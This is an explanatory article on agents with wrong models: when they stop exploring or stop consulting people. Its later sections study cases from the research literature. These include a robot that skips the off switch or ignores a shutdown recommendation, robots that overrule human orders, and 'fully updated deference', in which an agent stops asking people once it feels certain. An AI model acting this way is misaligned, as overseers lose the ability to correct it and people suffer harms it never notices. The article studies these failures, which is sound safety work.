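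In that test, with 100 participants and α at 0.147 or below, the robust gain was highest when every participant received version B. This kept the average error of the two estimates low, but an agent that had to choose between the versions would learn nothing about A and could not correct a wrong prior for it. The first version of the Gibbs expected information gain still divided the participants between the two groups. At α = 0.147, it assigned 39 to version A, and its error was slightly higher, at 0.076 against 0.071 for the robust gain.

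In larger problems, an agent must estimate the gain by simulation, and searching for the highest estimate tends to select a measurement whose gain is overestimated. In a ten-dimensional version of the straight-line problem with 256 simulated outcomes, this search fell short of the best possible gain by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.018 for a method that chose at random among measurements with high estimates. An agent that compares the highest of many noisy estimates with a cost may therefore keep exploring after the true gain has fallen below that cost.

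### When each measure tells the agent to stop

The agent doesn't decide when to stop in any of these experiments, but the formula for a normal mean shows how the measures would affect that decision. Suppose the prior variance and the assumed noise variance are both 1, and α is 1/9. After n observations, the variance s² is 1/(1 + n) under the ordinary posterior and 1/(1 + n/9) under the tempered one. The table gives the gain from the next observation, in nats, for each combination of posterior and measure. The last column assumes that an observation is worth making only if it gains more than 0.02 nats.

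| Posterior | Measure of gain | At the start | After 100 observations | Observations before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.347 | 0.0049 | 24 |
| Tempered | Robust | 0.053 | 0.0046 | 16 |
| Tempered | Ordinary | 0.347 | 0.040 | 212 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.053 | 0.00055 | 2 |

An agent that uses both the tempered posterior and the robust gain stops eight observations earlier than the ordinary agent, if the cost per observation is low enough for it to start. The ordinary agent's gain after n observations is ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)). This agent's gain is ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 9)), which is what the ordinary agent's gain would be after eight more observations. If an observation costs more than 0.053 nats, this agent never starts. According to Abdulsamad and colleagues, the revised version of the Gibbs expected information gain coincides with the robust gain in linear regression,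 so it would give the same stopping point here.

Tempering only the posterior makes the agent overestimate how much it will learn. It remains uncertain for longer, but calculates the next observation's gain as if it were going to count that observation in full. After 100 observations, it expects to gain 0.040 nats from the next one, but its uncertainty falls by only 0.0046 nats because it discounts the observation when it updates. It therefore keeps collecting observations that it will mostly discount. If only the information measure is robust, the agent underestimates the gain, because it discounts future observations after counting past ones in full.

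With a fixed α, nature's budget shrinks as the agent learns. If the budget for each observation is fixed instead, the gain can reach exactly zero, because nature needs only s²/(2σ²) nats to make the next observation independent of the mean. If the budget is 0.01 nats, this happens once s² falls to 0.02, which an ordinary posterior reaches after 49 observations. The agent would then refuse even free data, because it assumes the worst case, in which they reveal nothing. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe the choice of α as a judgement the experimenter makes before seeing data, and say that adjusting it as data accumulate is still an open problem.

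The comparison can reverse when the value of data is measured in reward instead of nats. Suppose the earlier agent, whose estimate of a risky option is two standard deviations below the safe one after 24 observations, can take 100 more. The ordinary agent values those observations at 0.80 nats, and the agent that uses the tempered posterior and the robust gain values them at 0.70 nats. In reward, the ordinary agent values them at 0.0008 per later choice. An agent that tempers its posterior and discounts the new observations in the same way values them at 0.068 per later choice, more than 80 times as much, because it thinks they are much more likely to change its choice. If 100 choices remain and each observation reduces reward by 0.01, the ordinary agent stops, while the tempered agent takes the observations.

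For the first observation, tempering lowers the value in reward as well as in nats. If the true noise variance is 9, the tempered agent's figures are correct. The ordinary agent then explores for eight observations too many when judged in nats, though it can stop far too soon when judged in reward.

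## Can an agent find out that its model is wrong and resume exploring?

An agent can discover that its model is wrong only if its data contradict the model. Many misspecified agents collect such data, and a simple check would expose the error. But if an agent has settled on an action whose results its model predicts correctly, its data contain no sign of the error. To discover it, the agent needs a reason, independent of its own value estimates, to try other actions.

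### When the data contain no sign of the error

In the earlier two-arm example, the agent has locked on to model V and pulls only arm 1, which V describes correctly. A statistical test that rejects a true model 5 per cent of the time will also reject V 5 per cent of the time, no matter how much data the agent collects, because V and the true model give the same probabilities to everything the agent sees.

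Only arm 2 can provide evidence against V, and each pull would provide 2 nats of it on average. After four pulls, the same test would reject V about 98 per cent of the time. But an agent that is nearly certain of V expects to lose 4 units of reward over those four pulls and learn almost nothing useful.

Other misspecified agents already have evidence that their model is wrong. In the earlier run of 516 heads in 1,000 flips, the agent was almost certain that the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Such a coin would give about 600 heads, and 516 is more than five standard deviations below that. A *predictive check* compares the data with the model's predictions in this way.

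The patient seller who switches between two prices forever could also use such a check. Fudenberg and colleagues consider the objection that the seller would notice that its beliefs never settle and would reconsider its model. They reply that every record of profits has some probability under the model, so the cycles are unlikely but possible, and a Bayesian need not reject the model. They add that the analysis can describe what happens before a seller that is not fully Bayesian tests its model and rejects it.

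The first reply is correct, but it shows that a Bayesian seller's beliefs don't respond to evidence against its whole list of models. If profits have a noise level σ of 1, ten years of cycling typically make the record hundreds of millions of times more probable under the true profit function than under either model. The seller still expects to gain nothing from a check, because it is certain that one of its models is right.

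Under the second reply, the cycling lasts until the seller checks its model and has enough data to reject it. The two-year check described earlier would take 200 years if σ were 10 instead of 1.

An agent that runs a new test of its model every month, at the 5 per cent significance level, will reject a correct model about once in 20 months, and may restart exploration each time. A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real error. Rejecting a model also doesn't give the agent a new one to act on.

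### Switching to a rival model

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that starts with one model and compares it with a single rival, acting on one model at a time. The agent calculates the *Bayes factor*, the probability of all its data under the rival divided by their probability under the initial model, with each probability averaged over that model's prior on its parameters. The agent switches to the rival if this ratio exceeds a threshold, and switches back if the ratio falls below one divided by the threshold. Ba notes that statisticians have recommended a threshold of 20 for strong evidence.

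Under this rule, the agent that believes V never switches, even if the rival model is exactly true. Both models predict an average of 1 for arm 1, so the Bayes factor stays at exactly 1. An ordinary Bayesian would do better here if it gave the true model enough probability. With 60 per cent on the truth and 40 per cent on V, it would expect 1.2 from arm 2 and pull it. Ba's agent ignores the rival when choosing actions until the data favour the rival. Ba defends this assumption by arguing that people cannot assign sensible probabilities to every possible model of the world.

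Ba proves that V is typical of the wrong models that can survive. A model can survive against every possible rival, given a suitable prior over its parameters, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which an agent using only that model might stay permanently. The result holds for every threshold above 1.

For example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2. Average sales are (a + talent) × demand, and effort costs a(a + 0.5). True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. An artist who wrongly believes their talent is 0 attributes good sales to high demand. At an effort of 1, sales average 4, which implies a demand of 4 and makes an effort of 2 look best. At an effort of 2, sales average 6, which implies a demand of 3 and makes an effort of 1 look best. No single level of demand fits both results, so the artist eventually abandons this model for a correct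 competing model.

An artist who wrongly believes their talent is 2 blames poor sales on low demand and cuts effort to zero. Sales then average 2, which is what the model predicts if demand is 1, and zero effort is the best choice at that demand. So the overconfident artist can keep the wrong model forever, losing 0.5 a round. In this example, comparing models corrects the agent that keeps changing its mind but not the one that has stopped exploring.

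In an earlier version of the paper, Ba finds the same pattern among investors. Extremely optimistic investors trade and gradually learn what the market is like, while extremely pessimistic ones stay out and never learn that they are wrong.

If a model is not self-confirming, a rival with predictions only slightly closer to the truth is enough to displace it. Suppose the shop in the earlier pricing example has settled on a price at which its model predicts sales of 6, but actual sales average 4.5. If the noise has variance 1, a rival that predicts 5.9 gains 0.145 nats a period and passes a threshold of 20 after about 21 periods. An agent that can imagine only small changes may therefore abandon its first model, although the new one will also be wrong.

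The switching rule can also make an agent abandon a correct model. Suppose a task succeeds half the time, and the agent's model allows success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, with a prior probability of 4 per cent on 0.5. A rival model allows only 0.5. As data accumulate, the Bayes factor in favour of the rival approaches 1/0.04, or 25, so an agent with a threshold of 20 switches. This switch is harmless because the rival is also correct, but a simple wrong model can displace a correct one in the same way. The *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) considers news readers who start with a correct model of politics but are almost certain of one extreme when the truth lies in the middle. These readers will very probably switch to a rival model that allows only the two extremes.

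Letting the agent consider an unlimited number of rival models is also unsafe. Some model will always fit past data better by chance, so the agent may abandon even the true model. The appendix proves a similar result for an agent that compares the best fit of each model instead of averaging over its prior. If there is no limit on how flexible the rival can be, this agent may abandon any model, whatever the threshold. The earlier version of Ba's paper restores the main results by limiting the number of rivals and raising the threshold to match.

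### Becoming cautious when the models fail

An agent that has no rival model can still trust its models less when they predict badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives the agent a list of models and a number λ for its concern that all of them are wrong. For each model q, the agent values an action by the lowest possible value of

expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × KL divergence of p from q,

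where p can be any distribution of outcomes. It then averages these values over its beliefs about the models. When λ is near zero, departing from the model is so heavily penalised that the agent simply trusts its models. When λ is large, it plans for the worst.

In the fair-coin example, an agent that is certain of the 0.6 hypothesis and has no concern that its model might be wrong values a bet on heads at 0.15 after the 0.05 fee. By the formula, the agent refuses the bet once λ exceeds about 0.3, even if it never considers that the coin might be fair.

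In Lanzani's theory, λ, the agent's concern that its models are wrong, falls when the models explain past data well and rises when they do not. An agent that is too lenient about the models' failures ends up acting as if it had no concern, and if its actions converge, they converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An agent that is too demanding treats early bad luck as proof of a bad model and ends up planning for the worst case. A "statistically sophisticated" agent falls between these two and adjusts its concern using a likelihood-ratio test of its models.

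Lanzani shows that only the sophisticated adjustment has both of two properties. First, the agent earns at least the best payoff it could guarantee itself, even if its models are wrong. Second, if the models include the truth, the agent's concern that they are wrong causes no losses beyond those of ordinary self-confirming traps. The first property would protect the agent with the fair coin, which can guarantee itself 0 by never betting. The second does not remove the traps themselves, because V predicts arm 1 perfectly and an agent that has settled on V therefore has no reason for concern.

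The sophisticated agent can cycle between cautious and bold actions. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank's models explain the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned that they are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models predict the results of that policy badly, so the concern returns and the bank goes back to the conservative policy. The bank keeps retesting the aggressive policy only because that policy looks best under its models whenever concern is low.

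Greater caution can also reduce exploration, because the agent often learns least from the safe action. Ba cites a 2019 result by Battigalli and colleagues that aversion to ambiguity, a related kind of caution, makes an agent more likely to get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium. Lanzani's main model does not determine how much payoff an agent should give up for information, because its agent cares only about the present payoff.

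### Enlarging the list of models

The slow learner of Bervoets and colleagues in effect adds every mixture of its models to its list, which can correct serious errors. In one of their examples, an agent believes that diet and sleep affect health independently, but in fact diet also affects sleep. A mixture of models that lack this link can still reproduce it, so the slow learner's predictions become correct while a Bayesian's do not.

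After each observation, the agent moves its beliefs a fraction of the way towards the Bayesian posterior. These fractions must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as it is for 1/n and 1/√n. If the sum is finite, the agent in effect stops learning. If the fraction is constant, the beliefs never settle, but when it is small they are near the best mixture most of the time.

The theorem assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the data. In the V and G example, the mixture that best fits the data from arm 1 gives V all the weight, so an agent that pulls only that arm becomes certain of V anyway.

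In *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) enlarge the list of candidate functions on a schedule that does not depend on the data. Their method uses a Gaussian process to search for the best point of an unknown function. The process's *length scale* determines how far apart two points can be and still have similar values. The method gradually shortens the length scale to allow more complicated functions, so the list eventually includes the true function.

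Shortening the length scale restores the value of exploring by making the agent less certain about untested points. Suppose the agent has one exact measurement at a distance of 0.25 from an untested point, and uses a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. With a length scale of 0.5, its standard deviation at the untested point is 47 per cent of the prior value. With a length scale of 0.25, it is 80 per cent.

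Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that average regret per round goes to zero if the function class grows slowly enough. But the agent keeps enlarging the class even after it includes the true function, so exploration requires more and more evaluations. In five dimensions, halving the length scale creates 32 times as many separate regions to check. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, identify this lack of a stopping rule as a weakness. Their method adds shorter length scales while keeping longer ones in use. If the earlier method's regret bound is N times the bound for an optimiser with the right length scale, theirs is only log N times that bound.

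A model can also leave part of the world unspecified. In *infra-Bayesian* theory, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues, a hypothesis gives each action a set of possible outcome distributions. The actual distribution can be any in the set and can change each round. The agent judges an action by its worst case. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) prove regret bounds for such agents. The truth only has to stay within a hypothesis's sets, rather than match a hypothesis exactly.

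These bounds measure regret against the payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that arm 1 pays 1 on average and arm 2 pays somewhere between 0 and 2. The guaranteed payoff is 1, so an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret by this measure, even if arm 2 pays 2. If the agent's hypotheses also include one in which arm 2 pays at least 1.5, pulling only arm 1 could mean a regret of 0.5 a round. An agent with a good regret bound must then test arm 2. The designer still has to include that hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy also do not address how to make the calculations efficient.

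### What is an unknown model worth?

An agent that suspects its model is wrong might pay for a better one, but it cannot calculate the value of information in the usual way. That requires probabilities for what it might learn, and the agent has none for models it has not thought of. *Rational Misspecification* (Eilat and Eliaz, 2025) proposes an upper limit on what the agent should pay, which can be calculated without a prior.

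For each model consistent with what it knows, the agent calculates how much better the best action under that model would be than the action it plans to take. The largest of these differences is the most the agent could gain from better information. Eilat and Eliaz call the agent "rationally misspecified" if getting the information would reduce its payoff by more than this.

Suppose the agent that believes V knows from experience that arm 1 pays 1 on average, and also knows that no arm can average more than 3. These facts allow arm 2 to average 3, so the limit on the value of information about arm 2 is 2 a round. Under its own beliefs, the agent values that information at almost nothing. The limit stays at 2 however long the agent pulls arm 1, because those pulls reveal nothing about arm 2.

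The limit can be zero. If the agent knows that no arm can average more than 1, no consistent model makes arm 2 better, and the agent can stop exploring whatever its prior. But this kind of satiation requires knowledge that rules out a better option. Without such knowledge, the limit is very permissive. It shows when an agent should not explore, but an agent that explored whenever the limit allowed would investigate almost every untested option.

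### Exploring on a schedule

The agent can also try neglected options at set times or at random, regardless of the reward it expects from them. This supplies the missing data, but the agent must also interpret them properly. In the V and G example, the agent still became certain of V when it chose at random in 10 per cent of rounds. It should instead check V against the data from each arm separately. If it tries arm 2 with probability 1/t in round t, it makes about four tries in the first 31 rounds, which is usually enough to reject V. It can then compare the arms' average rewards and switch to arm 2.

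The table gives the expected number of forced tries for several schedules.

| Probability of a forced try in round t | First 1,000 rounds | First million rounds | If play never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 | 10,000 | No limit |
| 1/√t | 62 | 1,999 | No limit |
| 1/t | 7.5 | 14.4 | No limit |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the neglected arm really is worse by 1, the 1/t schedule loses about 14 over a million rounds, whereas a fixed rate of 1 per cent loses 10,000. Under the 1/t schedule, the number of tries grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the agent explores less and less often but never stops.

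No schedule of forced tries can both end and rule out a permanent mistake. If the probabilities of forcing a try of an arm at each step t add up to a finite number, as they do for 1/t², the agent will eventually make its last forced try, and unlucky results before then can leave it on the wrong arm permanently. If the tries are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, the agent will keep trying the arm forever.

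Thompson sampling makes such tries without a schedule, but it only tries actions that are best under some model on its list. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues study a version for a very wide class of environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for it over a whole planning horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected value of the agent's policy approaches the best possible.

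This agent could escape the dogmatic prior described earlier. About one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary prior, and a single rewarded deviation is enough to rule out the imagined punishment. However, the theorem requires the true environment to be on the agent's list, and in the V and G example it isn't.

An agent that explores without considering an action's calculated value also ignores the harm the action might do. If the punishing environment were the real one, a single deviation would permanently end all reward. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues need to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes to prove that average regret goes to zero. If mistakes can be irreversible, an agent that refuses an untested action may be avoiding a disaster or giving up a better option, and it cannot safely try the action to find out.

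## When would a misspecified agent stop asking people what they want?

An agent that works for someone can treat that person's preferences as unknown and ask questions to learn about them. It stops asking when it expects the answer to be worth less than the trouble of getting it. If its beliefs about the person are wrong, it can stop asking while it is doing harm.

### Asking permission as value of information

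*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U. The robot tries to maximize the value to the person but is uncertain about U.

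If the robot waits and the person judges without error, the plan goes ahead only when U is positive. Waiting therefore gives the robot the value of perfect information about U, which is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm.

The gain from waiting can still be tiny. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. By the formula in the first section, waiting is worth 0.0000018, which is less than the value of even a moment of the person's time. If U is really −1, the robot goes ahead and does harm each time, almost certain that it is helping. It would have learned that U is negative from a single veto by a person who never errs.

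An overconfident prior is more dangerous here than in the earlier section. An agent that tries a risky arm sees the payoff, but this robot does not observe U even after it acts. It learns about U only from the person's decision, a limitation of the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that stops asking can therefore do harm in every round without getting any evidence of it.

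### When the agent doubts the person's judgement

People make mistakes, and an agent should sometimes overrule them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model an error-prone person who allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). If β is close to zero, the person almost never errs, and if it is very large, the decision is nearly random. For a normal belief with mean m and standard deviation s, they show that the gain from waiting is

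s² × E[slope] − |m| × P(overrule).

The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and P(overrule) is the chance that the person rejects the option the robot would have chosen on its own.

With m = 1, s = 0.25 and β = 0.25, the person would approve a plan worth 1 about 98 per cent of the time. The gain from asking is 0.0066 − 0.0281, or about −0.02, so the robot would choose not to ask even if there were no penalty for asking. With s = 1, the gain from asking the same person would be about 0.06.

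A robot that underestimates how reliable the person is also learns too little from a veto. In this example, it would assume the first veto was probably a slip and still estimate U at 0.77. If it treated repeated vetoes as independent, it would need nine in a row before it thought the plan was harmful. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the assistant can also disagree because each sees only part of the situation.

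A designer could make the robot less certain so that it asks more often. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the person benefited most when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many possible actions.

### An error that makes every answer worthless

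In the example with the overconfident prior, the value of asking is small but positive. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake in the agent's reward model can reduce this value to exactly zero.

In the simplest game, a robot chooses between two actions. The first is worth 1 to the person. The second is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a preference only the person knows. A robot with the correct reward model would value perfect information about this preference at 0.5, because it would take the second action only when that action was worth 2.

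In 10 per cent of cases, however, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot values the second action at 2 or 54. It then chooses the second action whatever the person prefers, so it ignores the person's recommendation. In half of these cases the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain even in the best case.

Letting the person recommend a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot also thinks continuing is worth more than stopping. If a fixed rule makes the robot stop on command, the person can get an average of 0.9. Carey only works through errors in the reward function but says a wrong prior could cause the same problem. The earlier theorems about deference assume the robot has a correct posterior, which it doesn't have in these games.

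### Missing and superfluous features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that gets an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the options, then takes the option with the highest sum of features weighted by those estimates. If its model is correct and the person sometimes errs, the robot does better on average by occasionally disobeying than by always obeying.

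Suppose a person is choosing among ten hotels and cares about price and comfort, but the robot's model includes only price. Whatever weight the robot gives to price, it will rank either the cheapest or the most expensive hotel as best. The robot would therefore treat an order for any of the other eight as a mistake and overrule it.

In simulations with ten options and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues drew the person's preferences at random. Robots that lacked some of the features were less obedient than the right model would have made them, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features were more obedient than the right model would have made them, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is much safer than including too few.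 But their robot gets an order in every round without giving anything up for it, so the simulations test when it ignores people rather than when it stops consulting them.

The robot's estimation method also affects whether a wrong belief about how often the person errs changes its choices. If the robot uses the weights that best fit the orders, with no prior, its choices stay the same, because the wrong belief multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. A Bayesian robot's choices can change, because it relies more on its prior when it thinks the person errs more often.

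Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and tests each order separately to see whether any set of weights could explain it. If too many orders fail this test, the robot keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

Carey describes an error that such a check would miss. Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. While the person keeps choosing the good action, the robot predicts their orders perfectly, so the data contain no sign of the error, as with the agent that believed V. After the trial period, the robot always performs the bad action.

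### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with a correct model may eventually have no reason to ask people what they want. The LessWrong article *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which directed it at the research programme of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

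Suppose an agent thinks a person is equally likely to want A or B. It could produce 10 units of value if it knew which, so it expects 5 if it guesses. The person would get 7 without its help, so the agent would rather leave the matter to the person than guess. It would do better still to watch the person, learn the answer and then produce the 10 units itself. After that, it would gain nothing by asking more questions.

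An agent would not keep deferring to a person just because it could never learn what they want. If the person's behaviour reveals nothing about whether A or B is right, that behaviour must be about equally good under both, and a capable agent could probably find a course of action that is better under both. When no observation can reduce its uncertainty, the agent averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had one fixed goal.

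Milli and colleagues similarly prove that if their robot's estimate converges to the person's true preferences, it eventually follows an order only when that order is best. This does not harm the person, who gets what they want more often than they would by giving orders alone. But if the person actually wants C, which is not on the agent's list, the agent will usually still become certain of A or B and stop asking. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people like best.

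An agent that expects preferences to change would keep asking about them. Suppose the robot in the first example assumes that U drifts with a variance of 0.01 per round, and that each question lowers utility by 0.01. It would ask again after about 28 rounds, even if it considered only the current choice. But it could do harm in each of those rounds, and it would still ask only about the quantities in its model.

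### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

A person's behaviour can also show that the agent's list of possible preferences is incomplete. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. Suppose the person wants the cup upright, but the robot considers only the cup's distance from the table. The push also changes that distance slightly, so an ordinary learner wrongly concludes that the person cares about it.

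Their method measures how efficiently the push changed the features on the robot's list. The robot finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount, and subtracts the square of that push's size from the square of the actual push's size. The robot's confidence that it understands the correction is inversely proportional to the difference, and it learns less from the push when it is less confident. If a downward push of 1 is enough to bring the cup closer to the table, a push with an extra sideways component of 0.3 gives a difference of 0.09. A sideways component of 3 gives a difference of 9, which makes the robot a hundredth as confident.

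Twelve people tested the method on four tasks. When they corrected a feature that was not on the robot's list, the robot ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push. There was no significant difference when the feature was on the list. Participants also reported fewer unintended changes, but did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

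*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm so that the cup stayed away from a laptop, which was on the robot's list, and ten of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis. From a different starting position, however, some routes avoided both the person and the laptop, and the robot became confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

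Longer lists of hypotheses make such mistakes more likely, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues therefore recommend varied demonstrations. Their method also can't tell whether a preference is missing from the list or the model of how people make mistakes is wrong.

They suggest that a robot with low confidence in every hypothesis could stop and ask for clarification, or discard the correction and carry on. The user study tested only reduced learning, which keeps the robot from drawing a false conclusion but does not help it learn what the person wants. The method also needs someone to intervene. A person can push a robot arm at any time, but an agent that works out of sight and no longer asks questions may receive no corrections.

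### Language models that ask or act

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that decides whether to ask a user for clarification by weighing the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. Many other methods ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. A 10 per cent doubt may justify asking about a medicine but not about a film.

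The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also counts what the agent could learn by acting and letting the user correct it. A language model scores each action under each hypothesis about the user's intent, and the agent averages these scores, weighted by its current beliefs. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent can learn after it acts, if the user notices the mistake and can still correct it.

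These calculations still depend on the agent's list of intentions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no positive net value as information if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the values of its actions. Suppose a user who needs step-free access asks for a hotel, but all the agent's hypotheses concern price and location. Under the agent's model, a question about access could not change its choice, so it books without asking.

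Detecting this kind of error requires measuring the value of a question without using the agent's beliefs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) does this by inserting clarifications at different points in long tasks and measuring how their value depends on timing. Each task in the *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) benchmark is an optimisation problem in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. A solver calculates how much worse the decision would be without each fact. Comparing that figure with the agent's own estimate would show which useful questions the agent considers worthless.
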